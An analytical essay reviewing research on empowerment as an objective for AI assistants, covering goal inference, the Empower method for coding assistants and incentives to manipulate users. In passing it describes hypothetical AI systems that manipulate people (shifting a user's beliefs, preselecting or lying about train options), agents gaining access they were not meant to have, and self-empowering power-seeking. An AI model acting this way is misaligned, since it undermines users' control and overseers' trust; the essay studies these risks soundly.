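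One assumption is that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Someone who misunderstands the controls may not, and their actions can then greatly affect the future without getting them anything they want.

Another assumption is that every state is equally likely to be the person's goal. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions would need a correction term. Real people care about a few outcomes and are indifferent to most. An example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows what can go wrong in that case. A machine can give someone either seven useless switches or access to four goals. A person who only pursues their goals would leave the switches alone, so their actions would carry no information with the switches and 2 bits with the goals. An assistant maximising effective empowerment would then correctly choose the goals, while one maximising ordinary empowerment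 would choose the switches. But someone who flipped the switches at random out of boredom could generate as much as 9 bits, and an assistant that had learned from this behaviour would prefer the switches.

The theorem also assumes that the person can reach every state, given enough time. The proof uses this to treat the distant future as independent of where the person is now. The assumption fails when an action can't be undone, such as crashing the lander or signing away a house. An action can then have a huge effect on the future because it destroys something, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this kind of influence goes with higher reward.

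Finally, the result holds only for a sufficiently long horizon, so it guarantees nothing for an assistant that looks only a few steps ahead. Even with a long horizon, it may guarantee very little. Myers and colleagues scale rewards so that the lifetime total cannot exceed 1. If the person can always get back to any state, a single action changes that total by less and less as the horizon grows. The modelled person then has hardly any reason to prefer one action to another, so one can infer little about their goal from their actions. Effective empowerment shrinks towards 0, and the guaranteed reward shrinks with it.

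The same paper contains a remark about mutual information that isn't true in general. It equates mutual information with a maximum. For each action, one can measure how far the futures that follow it differ from the average future, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The remark says that mutual information is the largest of these distances:

$$I(a;\,s^+ \mid s) = \max_a D_{KL}\big(\rho(s^+ \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\rho(s^+ \mid s)\big)$$

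Mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action. If the driver at a junction uses one road 90% of the time and another 10%, the distance is 0.15 bits for the usual road and 3.32 bits for the rare one. The weighted average, 0.47 bits, is the mutual information, whereas the remark would give at least 3.32 bits. The two agree only at channel capacity, when the person already chooses actions in the way that conveys the most information.

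The algorithm uses the average, so it isn't affected. But Myers and colleagues use the remark to describe their assistant as expanding the range of futures a person can reach. That describes ordinary empowerment, because effective empowerment doesn't count options the person never uses.

### How far ahead should the assistant look?

An assistant may not need to know what someone wants, but it needs a horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks, and the right horizon can depend on the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed this with simulated pairs of agents on a grid. One agent, the leader, had already learned to go for an apple. The other, a helper, earned reward for the number or variety of states the leader might reach.

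In the first test, a door separated the leader from the apple, and only the helper could hold it open, by standing on a switch. Helpers with a long horizon held the door open, but those that looked only a step or so ahead did nothing useful.

In the second scenario, the door was always open, but the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers with a long horizon stayed out of the way. Some helpers with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, the only thing it wanted. They did this to preserve the leader's options, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go next.

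Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Assistance via Empowerment on the same tests with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3 and left the dead end clear only with a horizon of 1, so none of the three worked in both tests. They suspect that the proxy was partly measuring the helper's own freedom to move.

For larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues simplified their measure to the entropy of the leader's next action, which is high when the leader might do any of several things. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. A helper rewarded for the leader's entropy served the leader about as well as one that earned the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for entropy protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. They think this is because the entropy reward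 comes at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

These results are impressive for helpers that were never told what the leader wanted. But Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the entropy directly from the leader's policy, which nobody could do with a person. A person's next action can also be hard to predict because they are confused, and the measure can't distinguish confusion from having good alternatives.

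Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, ran into the horizon problem with data from real people. They wanted to score control interfaces, such as eye-tracking keyboards, without knowing what the user was trying to do. Their score was the mutual information between a user's commands and the changes that followed. In its final form, the score predicted success fairly well in four of five datasets from earlier studies.

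Reddy and colleagues first measured people's influence only one step ahead, which gave a misleading result for a set of Lunar Lander games with a copilot. The influence score was lower when people did better, because the copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of their commands, which reduced their influence over the next moment. When Reddy and colleagues measured influence over the end of the game instead, the score rose with success, since a player who hasn't crashed can still affect where the craft lands. They acknowledge that choosing the right interval requires knowing roughly when the user wants their commands to take effect.

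Reddy and colleagues also ran a live study, in which 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements the software had rotated by a random angle. Rotation doesn't change how much influence a person has over the cursor, so empowerment alone couldn't pick out a usable angle. They assumed that people give less consistent commands through a confusing interface, and their score favours consistent ones. In under 30 minutes, the software found settings that let people reach targets faster than random rotations did. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or a fully inverted one, which is easy to learn but which hardly anyone would ask for.

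### Goal inference with a very long list

Goal inference has also improved since 2020, so the 50% success rate with a long list understates what it can do now. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person could see the house plan, and there were more than $10^{400}$ possible plans.

No program could go through such a list one entry at a time, so the assistant predicts which type of block belongs at each position in the grid. It also predicts what the person will do next and plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. When it is still unsure of the plan, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined where it goes. If it builds a wall too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the rest of them.

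Sixteen people each built the same house alone, with Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert.

A long list of possible goals therefore doesn't prevent the assistant from helping if the goals share enough structure for it to learn from. The problem of missing goals remains. The assistant had never seen the particular houses in the test, but every plan came from the same collection of houses that people had built in an earlier study, so the results don't show what it would do for someone who wanted to build a ship.

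### When to infer the goal and when to leave options open

None of these studies compared an options objective with strong goal inference in the same task with real people, so the block grid is still the best direct comparison. Its results can show how sure an assistant should be of its list of possible goals before relying on it.

At the centre of the grid, goal inference with a correct short list of goals took 2.23 fewer steps than empowerment. When the list omitted the person's goal, 45% of trials failed. If each failure counts as 1,000 steps, the time limit, goal inference is better on average only if the goal is missing less than about 0.5% of the time. If someone can step in after 20 steps and correct the mistake, that threshold rises to about 27%. Goal inference therefore suits tasks with few, known goals and mistakes that are easy to correct, such as choosing which of two cups to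 hand over. Empowerment is safer when the person could want almost anything, or when the wrong help is hard to undo.

An assistant could also switch between goal inference and empowerment. Du and colleagues observed that their goal-inference assistant could have escaped its deadlocks by switching to empowerment when the person got stuck. To do so, it would have to detect that its list of goals was wrong. One way is to add "something else" to the list, as a goal under which every action is equally likely. In the kitchen and garage example, if all three entries start out equally probable, "something else" reaches 75% after the same five steps, which is a reason for the robot not to rely on its list.

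Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that gives control back to the person when none of its known goals explains their commands. It then watches what they do and adds the new goal to its list. In a user study, it did as well as usual on goals it knew and better than earlier methods on goals it didn't. Giving back control is a modest way to keep someone's options open, since it doesn't clear any obstacles. A robot that switched to increasing the person's options at that point could keep helping while it learned.

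The two aims can also share one formula. Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by adding up how well they could attain each goal on a list, without estimating which goal the person has. A designer could give each goal $g$ a weight $w(g)$ equal to its inferred probability:

$$\log_2 \sum_{g} w(g)\, C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

$C(s,g)$ is the person's capability for the goal, as before, and $\zeta$ is the exponent that favours dependable options. With equal weights, the assistant keeps all the goals within reach. As evidence builds up for one goal, the assistant concentrates on it. Heitzig and Potham avoid such weights because they think that people's goals change and that observers can't reliably identify them. A compromise would be to give every goal a minimum weight, so that the assistant never treats any of them as worthless, but this would not protect the person who wants the garden if the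 garden isn't on the list.

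## Can a language model be trained to leave decisions to its user?

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed a method called Empower. Their coding assistant writes only what almost anyone would write next, then stops and leaves the next choice to the programmer. If an assistant instead added thirty lines after the first line of a function, they would contain guesses about how to store the data or what to do about errors, and the programmer would have to find and undo the wrong ones.

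### Where the suggestion stops

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. Empower uses these probabilities to prepare training examples. Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at some point and give a model everything before the cut. They multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the program's next tokens, and keep the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold.

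Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running products are 0.90, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19, so with a threshold of 0.5 the example ends after the third token. The first three tokens might complete the opening of a loop, and the fourth might begin the line that determines what the loop does.

In symbols, the length of the stretch is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

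where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, and $\hat\pi$ is the probability from the predicting model. The threshold $\eta$ is in bits, and the product has to stay above $2^{-\eta}$, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to $\eta = 1$.

Ellis and colleagues then fine-tune the assistant (train it further) on these shortened continuations. The assistant learns when to stop as well as what to write, so nothing has to compute the product while someone is typing. The method needs no user ratings or tests of the code.

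Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on programs that another language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote for 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They kept both correct and incorrect solutions. The predicting model was the assistant's own model before the extra training, and its input included the code but not the problem. If its input had included the problem, it could have predicted more of each solution, and the assistant would have learned to write more for the user.

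The rule doesn't detect choices directly. With a threshold of 0.5, a suggestion whose tokens each have a probability of 0.97 ends after the 22nd token, although none involves much of a choice. The rule keeps a 60/40 choice at the start of a suggestion, because 0.6 is above 0.5.

### From predictable words to empowerment

The argument for the rule starts from effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. Here the action is what the person writes next, $\ell^H_{n+1}$, and the later state is the text at some later point, $\ell^+$:

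$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The inequality holds exactly, because the subtracted entropy can't be negative. If an observer can already guess the next words, the observer learns little from them about anything later. The person therefore gives up little empowerment by letting the assistant write those words, and can spend their effort on words that have more effect.

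Nobody knows how likely a particular person is to write a given text, so Ellis and colleagues use the predicting model's probabilities instead. They also estimate the entropy, which is an average over everything the person might write, from only the text the person did write. They call the result a rough approximation that works well in practice.

Substituting the model's entropy for the programmer's true entropy can break the bound. Suppose the model gives one way of writing a line a probability of 95% and another way 5%, but the programmer uses each half the time. The model's entropy is 0.29 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. The rule will therefore underestimate how much of the decision it takes from people with unusual habits or aims.

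Using a single sample instead can teach the assistant mostly to write the popular option. Suppose nine writers in ten choose one option and the tenth chooses another. The common option then has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and the rare one 3.32 bits. With $\eta = 1$, the training examples from the nine can continue past the choice, while the example from the tenth stops there.

Even with perfect probabilities, the measure depends on which differences count. If nobody deletes anything, the later text still contains the words the person wrote, so the subtracted entropy is zero and empowerment equals the entropy of those words. Choosing between two variable names then counts as much as choosing between two ways of handling private data, if both choices are equally hard to predict.

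### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer knew the problem. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added its own code, up to 10 tokens at a time. The test used 554 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and a solution counted only if it passed every test case.

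The baseline assistants were the same models without fine-tuning, and versions fine-tuned to write a fixed or random number of the next tokens. The table compares Empower with the version fine-tuned on 20-token continuations and the assistant without fine-tuning.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with 20-token fine-tuning | Solved with no training | Gain over fine-tuning |
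|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 107% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 151% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 191% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 72% |

The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. That is hard to reconcile with these rates, which give average gains of 117% with one simulated programmer and 98% with the other. Only one pairing comes close to 192%. The abstract of the later conference version omits the figure.

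The fine-tuned baseline was also weak. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer, 20-token fine-tuning made every assistant worse than no training. Still, Empower had the highest success rate in all six pairings, including against assistants fine-tuned on 10-token continuations of the same programs. This is good evidence that choosing the stopping point by predictability works better than stopping after a fixed number of tokens.

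Ellis and colleagues also used a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct solution scored $0.999^{\,0.1r + 0.5w}$, where $r$ is the number of suggested tokens the programmer read and $w$ is the number the programmer wrote. Reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 gives 0.82. Empower scored highest on this measure too, though Ellis and colleagues assumed that reading a token takes a fifth of the effort of writing one.

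None of this measures how much control the user keeps, because the simulated programmer wanted only to pass the tests and so had no preferences among working programs that the assistant could override. It also couldn't change code it had already written, and it had instructions to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bug. Ellis and colleagues don't report how often the programmer passed the tests without an assistant, so we can rank the assistants but can't tell how much any of them helped.

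### What eighteen programmers preferred

The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on a small Python problem, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

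Both assistants in the user study used Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower. The baseline had no extra training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. The study therefore doesn't compare Empower with the fine-tuned assistants from the simulation.

| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
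| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031, so chance is an unlikely explanation either way. Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant (61% to 39%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

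The acceptance rate was 31% (1.9 percentage points) higher for Empower than for the baseline, and Empower made 38% fewer suggestions. These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the baseline. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, but its suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from the baseline.

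People may simply have liked getting fewer and shorter suggestions. Comparing Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens, whose suggestions would have been about as long, would have shown whether it mattered where the suggestions stopped. Ellis and colleagues chose the 20-token limit because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it to the other baselines. The participants had also already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they used either assistant, and an assistant that saves typing is more useful to people who know what to write next than to people who are still deciding.

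The version of Empower that people liked was also much less restrained than the one in the main simulation. In the simulation, $\eta$ was 0.32, so the product had to stay above 0.80. In the user study, $\eta$ was 4, again set after the pilot, and the product could fall almost to 0.06. With the four tokens from the earlier example, the simulation's rule would stop after the second. The user study's rule would keep all four, including the one with a probability of 0.3, and could even continue through three evenly balanced choices in a row. Some of those choices may have been obvious to anyone who had read the problem, which the predicting model was not given. But the study is weak evidence that people prefer an assistant that stops at every real choice, because the assistant they used was not trained to do so.

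### Predictable lines that carry a decision

Empower treats predictable text as unimportant, and a study of code for designing computer chips gives this some support. *EARL* (2025) measured uncertainty at more than 210,000 generated tokens and found it concentrated where the code branches into different functions, not in routine syntax.

However, some decisions are very predictable. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight language models to write the first code for a database project, 100 times each. Every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its answers. A choice made 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a rule like Empower's would probably let the assistant write the line that loads the library, but that line commits the programmer to a way of working with the database for the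 rest of the project.

Often the default is fine, and it saves someone from choosing. But Twist and colleagues also looked at 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use NumPy, a library for numerical work, and found that models used it in answers to 192 of them. The default was often unnecessary, and a programmer who doesn't know the alternatives has no reason to question it.

Programmers need to check the places where a suggestion could be wrong, and probability is also a poor guide to those places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code that contained errors. Highlighting the least probable tokens helped no more than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit helped people work faster and make better-targeted edits. In one example, the code had a 1 where it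 needed −1, but the probability highlight fell on the function's name, which could have been almost anything and didn't need to change.

The edit-based highlights had an unfair advantage because they came from people who had corrected the same code. Still, the result suggests that Empower might work better if the assistant learned to stop before the kinds of lines that people later change, as well as before lines to which a model assigns low probability.

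This matters more outside code completion. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an assistant could carry out actions a person would predictably take, such as steps in using an application. Suppose someone confirms 99 out of every 100 bank transfers. The confirmation has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so by this measure the person would lose almost nothing if the assistant clicked the button for them, even though the button is there to let them stop the hundredth transfer.

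### What acceptance and approval leave out

People can accept a suggestion without judging it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students an assistant that suggested one line at a time. To check whether students were judging the suggestions, it occasionally made a deliberately misleading one, such as counting down where the student needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key failed far more of these checks (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything fails every check. For the same reason, a high acceptance rate can't show that users are in charge. Keeping suggestions to a single line, which is close to what Empower does, didn't prevent the problem.

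Acceptance rate was a poor guide to how much an assistant helped, even in the Empower simulation. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer and Llama 3.1 as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from the untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens and solved 15.6% of problems. With the Empower assistant, it accepted 32% of suggestions and solved 28.2% of problems.

Approval has a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the Claude assistant had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over personal judgements and decisions, received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message it had drafted that didn't feel like their own. Most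 of these conversations concerned personal matters rather than programming. An assistant for writing would face such matters too, since it may be asked for an apology that the user ought to write, even if the wording is entirely predictable.

A better test of control would measure whether people know what has been decided on their behalf. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 14 programmers in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, using a tool called Aporia. Before writing code, Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, keeps the answers in an editable list, and turns each answer into tests. For software that manages conference submissions, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. An ordinary agent might hide them by default and mention it deep in a long plan, and the programmer might never consider hiding the authors' names as well.

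Participants understood the finished program more accurately with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. Empower was not part of the comparison, but the result points to a limitation of its approach. When Empower stops, the programmer can make the next choice, but nothing signals that there is one. When it writes code that makes a predictable decision, the programmer may not notice that either. Questions take time, though, and Kasibatla and colleagues found in pilot tests that too many at once overwhelmed people. No published study appears to have tested an Empower assistant in this way.

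### Measuring the agent's own power

Researchers can also measure how much a language model itself affects its surroundings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner do this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), for agents that browse websites or use software tools. Their method, EELMA, turns text into lists of numbers and uses recorded runs of the agent to estimate its effective empowerment.

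An agent's score tended to rise with its success at tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of four groups of web-browsing tasks. In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration site. Its score was 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones (the score can be negative because it is an approximate estimate). Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access it was not meant to have.

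This is useful for monitoring, but a high score does not show whether the user is in control. An agent that takes over more of a task may gain influence while the user loses it, and Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment could produce one that seeks power in general. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure leaves out an agent's indirect influence on other people's beliefs and decisions.

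Applying the same estimator to the user's messages could test whether different instructions still lead to different results. Its scores would need careful checking. In one set of customer-service tasks, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many kinds of invalid commands and got back many kinds of error message. A user whose instructions failed in a different way each time could also appear to have a lot of control.

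## Does aiming at options remove the reason to manipulate?

One can check on paper whether an objective gives a machine a reason to steer people. Keep the person's options exactly as they are, change only which one the person takes, and see whether the machine's reward changes. If $O$ is the set of options, an objective passes this *fixed-options test* when

$$R(O, c) = R(O, c')$$

for any two options $c$ and $c'$ in the set. An objective that fails makes some choices worth more to the machine than others, so the machine has a reason to bring those choices about. Whether the person would mind is a separate matter.

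### Three objectives under the test

In engineering, an underactuated system is a machine with parts that no motor drives directly. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes influence-aware planning as control of such a system, with the person as one of those parts.

Suppose a driver can brake, hold speed or speed up, and a car with this kind of planner saves four seconds if the driver brakes. The driver has the same three options whichever one they pick, but the car's reward depends on which one they pick, so the objective fails the test. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the autonomous car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what the human driver does.

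Failing the test isn't always bad. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug. People tend to grab a mug in the way that's most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. The robot holds the mug out so that the comfortable grip also works for the shelf. Its reward depends on which grip the person uses, so it has a reason to steer them, but its objective is the person's comfort.

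Goal inference doesn't remove the reason to manipulate either. Suppose a robot has concluded that someone wants to go to the kitchen, and the doors to the kitchen and the garden are both open. The robot scores 1 if the person goes to the kitchen and 0 if they go to the garden, so it would gain by talking them out of going to the garden.

An assistant that keeps revising its estimate can count either destination as a success, which makes it look safer, but it may still have a reason to steer the person because some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health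 works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be satisfied with a result that might have horrified her when she made the request.

In another of their examples, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, but every later step scores +100 under his new ones, so the influence is worthwhile over any period longer than two steps. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also give a machine a reason to keep people as they were. For example, a therapy chatbot might encourage unhealthy thoughts because the patient endorsed them at the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either rewarded undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious to be much use.

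Empowerment doesn't refer to preferences, so it avoids that decision. It also passes the test at a single moment. Because it is a maximum over *every* way the person might act, it stays the same whatever they actually do, and a machine would gain nothing by talking a driver into turning left.

Counting a driver's feasible manoeuvres also passes, for a similar reason, as does Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power. Their measure adds up how well a person could attain each goal on a list, regardless of which goal the person actually has.

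Some objectives closely related to empowerment still give the machine a reason to manipulate people. Effective empowerment, for example, rises when a driver starts to use two roads more evenly. A machine that maximises it favours neither road, but it has a reason to make the driver less predictable.

One compromise with goal inference is to weight each goal by the probability that the person has it, but this also brings back a reason to steer. Suppose a person who tries is sure to attain an easy goal and has a 50% chance of attaining a hard one. With the exponent $\zeta$ set to 2, the weighted score is −0.11 bits if the machine is 90% confident that the person wants the easy goal, and −1.62 bits if it is 90% confident that they want the hard one. The machine's score therefore rises if the person starts acting like someone who wants the easy goal.

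Passing at a single moment is a limited result, because a choice made now affects which options exist later. A machine that adds up empowerment over time may still score higher if the person makes one choice rather than another.

### The test as a causal diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a general way to find incentives like these. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what, and look for routes from a machine's decision to its reward. A small diagram covers the case here:

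```
machine's decision ----> person's options ----> machine's reward
        |                        |                      ^
        |                        v                      |
        +----------------> option taken ------ X -------+
```

The machine can change what the person can do, and it can also affect what they choose without changing what they can do. The diagram leaves out direct effects of the decision on the reward, such as the fuel a car uses.

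Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* over some variable $V$, such as the option taken. Informally, the machine has one if its reward would change when its decision affected $V$ and nothing else. More exactly, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{V_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,U\,]$$

where $U$ is the reward and $U_{V_d}$ is the reward if $V$ alone responded as though the decision had been $d$. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $V$ to the reward. If no path exists, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If a path exists, there may be an incentive, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is.

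The fixed-options test checks for arrow X, which is present in an influence-aware planner but not in a pure options objective. An options objective still has the path along the top, from the decision through the person's options to the reward, so the machine may have an incentive to control those options. Designers want that incentive, as long as the machine increases the number of options in ways that people would welcome.

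Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for the number of clicks, posts can affect its reward by changing the user's opinions, so it may get more clicks by making those opinions more extreme and the user easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but the system still has a reason to find posts the user would like. This only works if the model predicts the clicks of the original user, not those of someone who has already read earlier posts.

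### Ignoring the effect on the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove a different arrow. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to harm it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. A machine with a path-specific objective scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

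$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ is the default, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would have been under the default. The calculation treats the machine's action as having no effect on $Z$, even though the action can affect $Z$ in the world.

In the simplest test, a machine has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary machine pushes the person in and takes the short path. A machine with a path-specific objective scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, this machine takes the short path.

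The merge example shows a drawback of this approach. Suppose a designer treats the other driver's movements as delicate, with waiting as the car's default action. The car then scores cutting in as though the driver would hold speed and collide with it, so it stays where it is. This removes the reason to make the driver brake, but it also means planning around people as if they won't respond, which is what Sadigh and colleagues objected to.

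A path-specific objective also gives the machine no reason to help. If the person is in a river, the machine walks past. An options objective would give it a reason to pull them out, since someone in a river can do much less than someone on land.

Neither approach prevents side effects. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to manipulate people therefore makes them safe only if their beliefs and preferences are *stable*, meaning unlikely to change for the worse without deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as hard to prove.

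Options objectives depend on the same assumption. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* learned from finished programs, so its training never rewarded it for changing what a programmer did next. It can still steer programmers by accident, for instance by spreading the use of an already popular library.

### What the task reward brings back

The results so far are for a machine that cares only about options. In practice, designers usually add the options term to a reward for the machine's own task:

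$$R = w_T\,R_{\text{task}} + w_E\,\mathcal{E}$$

The weights $w_T$ and $w_E$ set how much each part counts. If the person's options stay fixed and only the choice changes, the empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ cancels out:

$$R(O,c) - R(O,c') = w_T\,\big[R_{\text{task}}(c) - R_{\text{task}}(c')\big]$$

A robot that is also rewarded for its task still has its original reason to steer people, in proportion to the task's weight. Van der Heiden and colleagues gave the task a weight of 0.25 in their formula for the crowd robot, so the robot keeps a quarter of what it would have gained when someone stepped aside. Even a task reward only for avoiding collisions gives a robot some reason to prefer that people get out of its way.

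This matters less when the machine's task is to help the person reach their own goal. The copilot that Du and colleagues tested earned its task reward by landing where the player wanted to land, so any remaining incentive was to steer the player toward that goal. This matters more for a car or delivery robot, whose task serves someone other than the person it might steer.

A large weight on options can outweigh the incentive to steer people when steering would reduce their options. This is probably why the crowd robot didn't slow people down, since blocking someone's path leaves them fewer places to step. But some ways of steering people don't remove any of their options.

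Suppose an assistant helps someone choose between four trains, and the company that runs it earns 3 points if the person takes train A. Left alone, a quarter of people would choose A. The assistant could hide the other three trains, or it could list all four with A already selected, in which case 70% of people take A. The numbers are illustrative:

| What the assistant does | People who take A | Task reward | Empowerment | Total if a bit is worth 0 | Total if a bit is worth 1 |
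|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the other trains | 100% | 3.00 | 0 bits | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Lists all four, A preselected | 70% | 2.10 | 2 bits | 2.10 | 4.10 |
| Lists all four, none preselected | 25% | 0.75 | 2 bits | 0.75 | 2.75 |

Without the options term, the assistant hides the other trains. Once the term's weight exceeds 0.45 points per bit, the assistant lists every train and preselects A. It doesn't offer the plain list at any weight, because preselecting A earns 1.35 points more and doesn't reduce empowerment. The options term changes how the assistant steers, replacing a restriction that the person might notice with a default that they might not.

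Heitzig and Potham mention another possible design, in which a machine pursues some other objective but must not let people's power fall. If the designer measures power by capacity, this doesn't help either. The limit still allows the preselected list, and the machine still has just as much reason to steer people in ways the limit allows.

A designer could instead combine an options term with a path-specific task reward. The assistant would score its task as though the person had chosen from a plain list, which gives 0.75 points whatever the assistant does. It would then have no reason to preselect A, and the options term would still stop it from hiding the other trains. This requires someone to estimate what people would have chosen from a plain list and to prevent the assistant from influencing that estimate. It would also suit driving poorly, because the car needs to respond to what other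 drivers will do.

Some machines have no separate task reward. Heitzig and Potham's proposed machine aims only at human power, and the coding assistant had no task of its own. This design suits assistants whose only job is to help one person, as long as the company behind them doesn't later train them on sales or approval too.

### Steering that leaves every option open

Philosophers and economists have argued about this kind of influence since Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it forbids an option.

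An options objective also does not penalise manipulation that leaves every option open. The train assistant could preselect train A, list it first, describe the other trains by their delays and A by its arrival time, or falsely say that another train is full. These methods work through defaults, attention, framing and false belief respectively. In every case the person could still buy any of the four tickets, so empowerment stays at 2 bits.

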